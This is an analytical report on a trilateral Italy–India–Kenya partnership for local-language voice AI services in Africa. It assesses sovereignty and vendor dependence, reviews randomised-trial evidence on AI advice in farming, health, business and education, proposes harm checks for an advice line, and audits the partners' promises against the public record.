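In *Sovereign AI*, Wayan Vota (2026), who writes about technology and development, argues that sovereign AI mostly serves the company selling the chips, and that the public pays for them. He points out that the idea's loudest advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that "every country needs sovereign AI". He also argues that countries can't match the scale of the leading companies, since training GPT-4 alone cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

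A seller's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence of need, though it doesn't make the product useless. Vota criticises countries that want to train their own large models on their own machines, whereas the partnership mostly adapts small ones on a supercomputer that Europe has already paid for. Vota himself considers small models on local devices "technically sound and economically honest". Crane's test results partly support this. On a standard test of translation from English to Swahili, Swahili-Gemma scored 27.6, close to the 29.4 of a Gemma model 27 times its size. This doesn't show that Swahili-Gemma can give good farm advice, and Crane warns that it has only general knowledge.

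The criticism applies better to the next stage, when the partners hope to run models on African computers. The hypothetical line for 100,000 farmers needed only six processors, so a ministry that bought several hundred for the sake of sovereignty would have to justify the rest.

Another objection is that the partnership merely shifts dependence from American firms to Italian and Indian partners. In one way this understates the dependence, because the partnership still relies on American models and processors and adds reliance on the Italian and Indian partners.

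People can also come to rely on free help. Vota quotes a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance who made this point about Anthropic's work in Rwanda, where free training lowers the cost of adopting the company's products and many people may then have to use them. Free Indian software and free Italian computing time could have a similar effect. But the county would still have a working copy of VoicERA if EkStep left. If Cineca ends its grant, MsingiAI keeps its finished models but has to find another place to train new ones.

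The partners' best reply is that open code and local hosting make it cheaper to change vendors. EkStep advertises VoicERA for governments with "strict data sovereignty needs" and offers it for local servers as well as the cloud. A county would get this benefit only by running its own copy, since EkStep's version for India runs on India's national infrastructure. A county that changed vendors would still have to retrain staff, reconnect its price tables and move years of records, so Open Source For You overstates the benefit when it reports that VoicERA's interchangeable parts eliminate dependence on a single vendor.

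Control depends on contracts as much as on code. Vota proposes three questions for health projects that would suit the partnership equally well: where the model runs, who owns the data and the adapted model, and who pays after the pilot. A single county has little power to insist on good answers. Vota suggests that countries negotiate together, and the AI Hub's 18 African partners already have a forum where they could agree on common terms.

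A county could also test its independence before the launch. Its staff or a Kenyan contractor could disconnect the foreign services for a day, replace Swahili-Gemma with another model, and restore the line from the county's own copies without help from EkStep or Crane. If they managed this within a week, the county could cope with losing a supplier, but if nobody in Kenya could do it, the county would depend on its partners however open the licences were.

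## Testing whether people benefit

A county could control every part of its maize advice line and still run a service that does nothing for farmers. To find out, it should test four things in order:

- whether the answers are correct;
- whether the intended people use the service;
- whether they do anything differently as a result;
- whether their harvests, health or incomes improve.

This order comes from the Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank, released with two partners in April 2026. Testing in this order saves time because a team can find and fix wrong answers in weeks, while a harvest takes months. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, advises funders not to ask for impact trials too early. A tool can pass one test and fail the next, since farmers may hear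 correct advice about fertiliser but be unable to afford any.

### The four tests applied to FarmerChat

The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports results on the first three tests for FarmerChat, Digital Green's AI adviser. In one test of crop advice, further training raised the model's average recall, the share of correct points it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5, so it may still have missed nearly half. Recall also doesn't measure whether the model added anything false, so a reply that contained every correct point could get a perfect score even if it also gave a wrong dose.

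About 35% of FarmerChat's users are women. Interviews suggest that low trust makes women cautious about it. Cost matters too. Queries rose 31% when a phone company stopped charging for the data.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The research company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Around seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey, probably this one, said they had acted on the advice on their farms. But everyone interviewed had chosen to use the app, so the survey can't show what similar farmers did without it.

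Download counts are weak evidence of use and no evidence on the other three questions. MahaVISTAAR's millions of downloads, for example, don't show whether the farmers who most needed advice ever asked it a second question. Even heavy use is a poor guide to benefit. *Customized Advisory Services in India* (2025), from Precision Development, a non-profit that runs phone-based advice, notes that farmers who use a service less can still gain more from it.

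Measuring the benefit of a service usually takes a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered the service and who carries on without it. The two groups are then alike on average, so if they later differ by more than luck would easily explain, the service is probably the reason.

### Farm advice by phone

Text messages have had a small effect on what East African farmers do. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six randomised trials from 2015 to 2019 with over 128,000 people in Kenya and Rwanda. All six programmes recommended lime, which makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended fertiliser. The messages raised the share of farmers who followed the recommendations by about 2 percentage points. Repeating the messages helped a little, but adding a phone call from a field officer made no detectable difference.

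The researchers tracked what farmers bought, using sales records and discount coupons. The effect on lime looked larger when they asked farmers. In one trial, farmers whose answers didn't match the records were more likely to name sellers that hadn't stocked lime at the time. These results are a good reason to be wary of surveys like the one of FarmerChat users.

None of the six trials measured yields. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a large programme would bring benefits worth 46 times its cost, but their estimate relies on other research into how much lime and fertiliser increase maize yields.

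The closest match to a spoken advice line is Ama Krushi, a free service in the Indian state of Odisha that calls farmers each week with recorded advice. Farmers can also record a question and hear an agronomist's answer within a few days. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, offered the service to a random half of 13,675 rice farmers and surveyed 5,204 of the total over two seasons. Yields rose by 1.7% and total harvests by 4.1%, though the harvest estimate is more precise. In the second year, the share of farmers who lost more than half their crop fell from 21% to about 19%.

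The benefit depended on the weather. In areas with very heavy rain in the first year, harvests were 9% higher with the service, but where a river flooded in the second year, the service made almost no difference. A trial that lasted one calm season could therefore miss much of the benefit. The yield result is uncertain, because satellite estimates showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, which built the service, and a third sits on its board.

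FarmerChat is now in a randomised trial in Kenya's Nakuru County. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a plan to study 3,000 farmers in 600 villages and help those in half the villages install the app. The main outcomes are farmers' knowledge, their farming practices and their use of advice, while yields and income are secondary. The trial runs until March 2027, so its results can't yet guide the choice of the partnership's first services. A separate Kenyan pilot, described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, is due to finish in January 2027.

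### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Kenya has stronger evidence on AI in health. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Fewer errors should help patients, but these figures don't measure how much.

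*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in June 2026, tested whether the tool helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

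Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Some clinics treated far more patients from one group than from the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the AI, with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have helped patients a little or not at all.

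The model clearly improved clinicians' records, which more often contained appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Running the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool at least halved failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so its care may have less room for improvement than a rural public clinic's. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better.

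### Small businesses and schools

An AI adviser can also harm some users without a detectable effect on the average. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month randomised trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The adviser used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and worked over WhatsApp, according to *Does ChatGPT Really Help Small Businesses?* The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. But businesses that were weak at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while strong ones may have done over 15% better.

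The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the gap apparently came from which advice they followed. A newer model might therefore not close the gap unless it also helped people judge which suggestions suited them. Weaker users can still benefit, as in Odisha, where farmers who began with below-average yields harvested more with the service, mainly because they planted more land.

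Effects have been larger in schools. Researchers usually report them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a pupil from 50th place to about 40th in a group of 100.

Two trials from 2024 were early signs that AI tutoring could work in West Africa. In Ghana, pupils who used an AI maths tutor through a messaging app for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations, according to the review of earlier work in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). That paper also reports the second trial, held in nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students who won a lottery could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot while a teacher supervised. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who lost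 the lottery apparently got no extra English lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone reduces this problem because teachers used the AI in ordinary lessons. The trial covered 48 maths classrooms with 1,763 students for eight weeks, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the classrooms that used Gemini. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

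How students use AI seems to matter a lot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews one experiment in which guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations on a test taken without AI, while unguided use had almost no effect. In another experiment, neither kind of use helped, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

### What carries over to a spoken, offline service

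The best evidence on spoken advice comes from Ama Krushi, a service in which agronomists answered farmers' questions. It shows that spoken advice can work for people with basic phones, which most of its farmers had. But most of the AI trials used typed text, and Ama Krushi can't show how often an AI would mishear a farmer or invent a dose.

Ama Krushi also worked mainly by calling farmers. Only 4% of those offered the service submitted a question in the first season. The hypothetical Kenyan advice line may therefore get fewer calls than its cost estimate assumed, which was 20 a year from each farmer. A line that also calls farmers at planting time and after heavy rain would probably reach many more.

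The clinic and school trials used large online models with a professional in the room. A clinical officer could reject bad advice, and Nigerian teachers kept students on task. A farmer using a compressed model in Luganda, alone in a field, would have neither safeguard, so these trials provide little evidence about whether the farmer would be safe. Supervision would probably help farmers too. The partners could train extension officers or cooperative leaders to help people use the service, and test whether that improves results.

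A Rwandan study should provide more relevant evidence on speech. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record and transcribe consultations between community health workers and patients, then assess whether an AI could have helped. The study will test AI on real conversations instead of tidy typed questions, but it won't show whether patients recover faster.

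### How many farmers a yield trial needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a spoken advice line raises maize yields in western Kenya by 5%. The example assumes the following:

- Farmers without the line harvest 1.5 tonnes per hectare, roughly the Kenyan average since the 1990s according to Keenan, Bulte and colleagues, in *The promise of digital farmer services*. A 5% rise is 0.075 tonnes.
- The standard deviation of yields is 0.9 tonnes in both groups.
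- The 5% is an average over everyone offered the line, including people who never call.
- The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.
- Chance assigns half the villages to the line, because neighbours share advice. Ten farmers take part in each village, and the correlation between yields in the same village is 0.05.
- The team loses contact with 20% of farmers before the harvest, and has no yield records from earlier seasons.

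If yields in the same village were unrelated, the number needed in each group would be:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 / 0.075)² ≈ 2,258

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Farmers in one village share soil and rain, so ten of them provide less information than ten farmers from separate villages. The correction is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, which raises the number of farmers needed in each group to 3,274. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for losing contact with 20% of them gives about 4,093. Rounding up to whole villages gives 410 villages in each group, or 8,200 farmers in all.

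The number of farmers needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If only half the farmers used the line and each user's yield rose by 5%, the average rise would be 2.5%, and the trial would need about 33,000 farmers. Measuring yields before the trial would reduce the number needed. If those yields had a correlation of 0.5 with later yields, about 6,150 farmers would be enough to detect the original 5% rise.

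Under the main assumptions, the FarmerChat trial in Nakuru could reliably detect a yield rise of about 7.5%. It would probably miss a gain as small as the 1.7% found in Odisha, so a finding of "no significant effect" on yields wouldn't show that FarmerChat had failed.

Few of the partnership's 15 use cases could afford a trial of 8,200 farmers, but most could test for changes in behaviour instead. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of farmers who treat armyworm correctly would take about 1,280 farmers, on the same assumptions about villages and lost contact. If the true rise were only 2 points, as in the text-message trials, detecting it would take about 30,000 farmers. The partners could run one large yield trial for their most promising farm service and smaller behaviour trials for the others.

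A useful trial would also include a third group that gets recorded messages, to check whether conversation with an AI is worth roughly ten times the price. The hypothetical line costs $3.75 per farmer per year, while Ama Krushi cost only 37 cents when the state took it over. An acre of average maize produces about 600 kilos, so a 5% gain is 30 kilos, worth $9 at an assumed price of 30 cents a kilo. That is more than the line costs, but a 1.7% gain would be worth only about $3, which is less.

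### Catching harm early

A yield trial takes at least a season to produce a result, but a wrong pesticide dose can hurt someone the same day, so the team needs continuous checks, each with a stopping rule. The thresholds below are suggestions for the hypothetical line.

| Harm | Check | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | Crop scientists listen to every answer that contains a dose during the pilot, then to a weekly sample | After one confirmed dangerous dose, switch off all dose advice until the team has fixed the cause |
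| Outdated prices | Staff phone three markets a day and compare their prices with the line's | Stop quoting prices when the table is two days old, or when two markets differ from it by over 15% |
| Confident errors | Testers ask 100 questions a month that have no good answer, such as the dose of an invented pesticide | If the line gives a definite answer to more than five, send that subject to extension officers |
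| Women or poorer farmers left out | Staff survey callers each season and compare their sex, land and phones with those of local farmers | If either group's share of callers is over ten points too low, stop expanding until the gap closes |
| Nobody answerable | A tester makes a complaint every month | If no named official replies within two working days, suspend advice on pesticides, health and loans |

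Tests before the launch can't replace these checks. If crop scientists review 300 dose answers and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1% (roughly three divided by the number checked, at 95% confidence). With 100,000 farmers, the hypothetical line would take 2 million calls a year. If one call in 20 were about a dose, an error rate of 1% would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a year.

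The team should also compare results for different kinds of farmers, because a balanced set of callers can still include people the advice makes worse off. The Kenyan business trial would have looked harmless if the researchers had reported only the average. If poorer farmers' harvests fall while richer farmers' rise, the county should pause the advice that caused the losses, even if the average harvest has risen.

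Human supervision helps less than one might hope. In the Penda trial, doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice with a red alert and rated about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged that clinicians had wrongly followed or ignored the advice in 72% of these cases. If trained clinicians often misjudge an AI's warnings, an extension officer who handles difficult calls will need training and regular review too.

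Penda's trial is a better model for deciding who is accountable. Researchers had to report every serious incident to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the first 1,000 patients early and could recommend suspending the trial. The board's oversight mattered because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit. A farm advice line may have no regulator either, so the county should name an officer who can immediately stop the line's advice on a subject, and whose performance review doesn't depend on the number of calls.

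## Comparing delivery with the promises

By early December 2026, the partners had demonstrated working software but had not publicly reported launching any of the 15 use cases. The table compares their main promises with the public record, and none yet qualifies as "delivered". "Under way" means someone has reported specific work, "announced only" means nobody has reported a start, and "without public evidence" means results should be visible by now but aren't.

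| Promise | Date and source | Public record by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working group to guide and monitor the first 15 use cases | 20 February, Embassy of Italy in Nairobi | No named members, meetings or reports | Announced only |
| 15 use cases, launching "as early as 2026" | February, iAfrica | Two companies preparing farm pilots and one bank in talks in May; no list or reported launch | Without public evidence |
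| Services in agriculture, health, education, livelihoods and public services | 19 February, Kenya's Ministry of ICT | Farming and finance examples demonstrated in May | Agriculture under way; the others mostly announced only |
| Work across Africa | 19 February, Kenya's Ministry of ICT | Companies from Kenya and Uganda involved; talks covering Rwanda | Under way |
| 100 diffusion pathways by 2030, shared with a wider coalition | 19 February, Kenya's Ministry of ICT | Three examples from EkStep, none in Kenya or Italy | Under way |

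These labels rest on official announcements and on web and news searches up to early December. The searches covered the working group, the use cases, the two companies preparing pilots and the coalition's repository. They did not separately cover the bank, the guides that the partners promised in May, or later news from Kenya's ministry. They also left out the AI Hub's website, which is a likely place for a list of use cases, so checking it could change some of the labels.

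### The working group and the 15 use cases

The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi wrote in February that the working group "will also be established", without giving a date. Officials may have met since then without announcing it. The embassy's dated list of AI Hub news, which runs to 24 September, has no headline about the group or the use cases. But it has no headline about the New Delhi signing either, so this is weak evidence that the group doesn't exist.

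Searches are more likely to find a public service than a meeting, because the operator has to advertise the service to its users. Farmers, for example, can't call an advice line unless they know its number. The searches are therefore fairly good evidence that no use case has launched nationally. They are much weaker evidence that there are no small pilots, since a company might advertise a pilot only on local radio or in messages to its own customers.

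The deadline is loosely worded and may cover only the first service. If the partners meant all 15 services, they would have to launch them in less than a month or reveal that some are already running.

In June, Italy's ambassador to India, Antonio Bartoli, still described the use cases as a prospect. According to Kenya Star, he said Italian supercomputers could "provide an opportunity for more and more use cases", but gave no example of one in operation.

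It is also unclear who would report a delay. In May, Italy and India agreed that their foreign ministers would lead reviews of the two countries' action plan. Those reviews could cover the African work, but Kenya isn't a party to the plan. The trilateral working group would be the natural body to publish a progress report, and even a one-page list of services, places and start dates would settle most of the uncertainty.

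### Hello Tractor, Shamba Records and Equity Bank

In May, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development named two companies under the heading "Enterprise pilots getting ready". Hello Tractor helps farmers hire tractors, and Shamba Records is a Kenyan company that keeps digital records for farmers. The Hub called them "among" the farming partners, so there may be others. It did not say what the pilots would involve, when they would begin or how many farmers would take part.

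A web search on the two companies found no later news of their pilots. The pilots may have started without publicity, or the companies may still be waiting for a planting season. Both companies are sensible partners because they already have farmers as customers, so they can test a voice service without first recruiting users.

The talks with Equity Bank were at an earlier stage. The Hub described a partnership on use cases in Kenya and Rwanda as "under discussion". There is no public sign of an agreement, though banks often keep such talks private until they have a contract.

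Even if all three prospects went ahead, they would probably account for only three or four of the 15 use cases, depending on whether the bank's prospect counted once or separately for Kenya and Rwanda. The partners would still have to name 11 or 12 more.

### Which sectors and countries?

The most visible progress has been in agriculture. Financial services for farmers might also count towards livelihoods, but the partners have not named a pilot in health, education or public services.

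EkStep has a livelihoods service in India, BlueDots, that the partners could adapt. Job seekers call to describe the work they want, employers call to describe their vacancies, and the system matches them. EkStep reports that BlueDots found more than 10,000 openings in the district of Ghaziabad, while national job sites listed fewer than 100 there. This suggests that a voice service can find jobs employers don't advertise online, but the figures don't show how many people were hired. EkStep has not announced an African version, and the other voice services it lists alongside BlueDots are also Indian.

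The partnership's geographical reach is also hard to judge from official descriptions. The only African deployment described in the AI Hub's May release is the demonstration of VoicERA at GITEX Kenya. However, the release also states that VoicERA's code "is now deployed in Africa", which could suggest that Africans are already using it.

The AI Hub's 18 partner countries are a poor measure of the partnership's reach. Most have no named role in the voice work, and Uganda, where Crane AI Labs is based, isn't one of the 18.

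### Five promised documents

In May, the AI Hub listed five documents as "under development": use case templates, African design requirements, and guides to training models on Leonardo, hosting them in Africa and connecting them to VoicERA. The design requirements are meant to cover how people mix languages and decide what to trust, and to include a section on what Africa can teach India.

There is no public sign that the partners have finished any of the five. The training guide may be the easiest to complete, because Crane has already trained models on Leonardo and the Hub reported that the material was being prepared for public use. The hosting guide is probably the hardest, because the platform it would describe was unfinished in May.

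EkStep also offers five voice AI documents that are easy to mistake for these. They cover starting a first project, choosing a telephone provider, understanding the technology, using an open-source starter kit, and lessons from real projects. The starter kit might help a Kenyan team connect its own speech models to VoicERA, but none of the five titles mentions African languages, Leonardo or African hosting.

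The partners can start publishing before all five documents are complete. A rough integration guide now would help a team more than a polished one that arrives after the team has built its service.

### The agreements in Bologna

In June, the AI Hub announced seven agreements between African innovators and Italian and European companies. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes six:

| Parties | Purpose | Link to the voice partnership |
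|---|---|---|
| DeepLeaf and the Edmund Mach Foundation | Scientific testing of AI that detects crop diseases | None shown |
| IRIS Africa and the Africa Compute Fund | Wider access to AI infrastructure | Possible, through hosting |
| IRIS Africa and Chestify AI Labs | Wider use of AI in healthcare | None shown |
| IRIS Africa and Crane AI Labs | Local language technology and voice applications | Close in subject |
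| Twist, with Crane AI Labs and the Africa Compute Fund | Refurbished devices for offline voice AI | Closest in subject |
| Apodissi/Afrigene and Armstrong EdTech | AI-assisted and multilingual education | None shown |

The total of seven may count Twist's arrangement twice, because it involves two African organisations. Participants also shared a declaration on energy-conscious AI infrastructure, but the ministry says this is in addition to the commercial partnerships.

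None of the six agreements clearly belongs to the trilateral partnership. The ministry places them under the wider AI Hub and mentions the work with India and Kenya as a separate activity within the same framework. It names no Indian party to any of them.

Twist's offer of devices could help the voice work a lot, because the cost of a suitable phone is a major obstacle to running AI offline. But Twist, which the Italian firm Quadrivio Group has invested in, has only "expressed interest" in supporting the deployment. The ministry doesn't say how many devices there would be, what they would cost, where they would go, or whether they would be phones, tablets or something else. Any phones would also need enough memory to run the models.

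### Keeping the wider AI Hub separate

Most of the largest figures associated with the partnership come from other projects. DeepLeaf's founder, El Mahdi Aboulmanadel, said in March that the company served about five million farmers in eight countries, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya. The partnership itself has not yet reported any users, so counting those farmers among its results would greatly exaggerate its success.

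The Hub could also meet its goals for 2028 without launching any voice services with EkStep. Those goals include engaging more than 15,000 start-ups and building AI systems in 29 countries.

News since July has also mostly concerned other programmes. The Italian infrastructure money that Capital FM reported in September probably belongs to one of them. The partnership that UNDP and GSMA began in October also covers African language models and aims to turn pilots into commercial services, according to Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation*. India's government joined a scheme with the UN's telecommunications agency as one of ten pilot countries, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). That scheme includes African partners but is separate from the New Delhi letter.

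Through the AI 10 Billion Initiative, UNDP and the African Development Bank hope to direct $1 billion a year into AI over a decade. They plan to start in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027. UNDP (2026) lists voice advice for farmers in their own languages among the intended results. Keyzom Ngodup Massally, the AI Hub's director, led UNDP's delegation to the bank in October.

UNDP does not mention India or the letter in the October announcement. The initiative could still pay for services that the trilateral partners have designed. If that happens, the partners should report what each programme contributed, or the same farm service could be counted as an achievement of both.

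### The pace needed for 100 pathways

In a note first published in March, EkStep Foundation wrote that "several" pathways were already live and described three: MahaVISTAAR in Maharashtra, Ethiopia's farm platform, and Amul's dairy assistant. None is in Kenya or Italy. Ethiopia's government belongs to the wider coalition, but its platform launched about two weeks before the New Delhi letter, so the letter can't have led to it.

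The three pathways may not all count towards the promised 100 yet. EkStep calls MahaVISTAAR "the most fully documented pathway to date", so it is unclear how complete the other two are. EkStep refers questions to a secretariat called GIS, but doesn't say whether GIS decides when a pathway is complete. Searches found neither the promised repository nor a published total, so the number of accepted pathways is unknown.

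Suppose the three count and the coalition has no others. From the start of December 2026 to the end of 2030 there are 49 months, so the pace needed is:

(100 − 3) / 49 ≈ 2 pathways a month

If only MahaVISTAAR counts toward the target, the coalition would still need to add about two services a month to meet it. The three services launched over roughly nine months, from May 2025 to February 2026. At that pace of one every three months, the coalition would add about 16 by the deadline, for a total of 19.

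A steady pace may be too strict a test, because EkStep expects each pathway to make later ones cheaper. If the total instead grew by the same proportion every year, the coalition would need to multiply it by about 2.4 annually:

| End of year | Total pathways needed |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 |
| 2027 | 7 |
| 2028 | 17 |
| 2029 | 42 |
| 2030 | 100 |

On this schedule, the partnership would be on track with seven pathways by the end of 2027, but it would have to deliver 58 of the 100 in the final year. It could easily keep promising a late surge long after the target had become unrealistic.

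The target is still possible, partly because existing services can count towards the remaining 97. EkStep invites organisations to document AI systems they already run. It reports more than 50 active uses in one of its Indian voice programmes, and some of those might qualify. Divided equally, the remaining 97 would be about eight for each of the twelve founders, or two a year each.

That would be good progress for the coalition, but it could happen with very little work in Africa. Reports of the shared total should therefore name the country and partners for each pathway.
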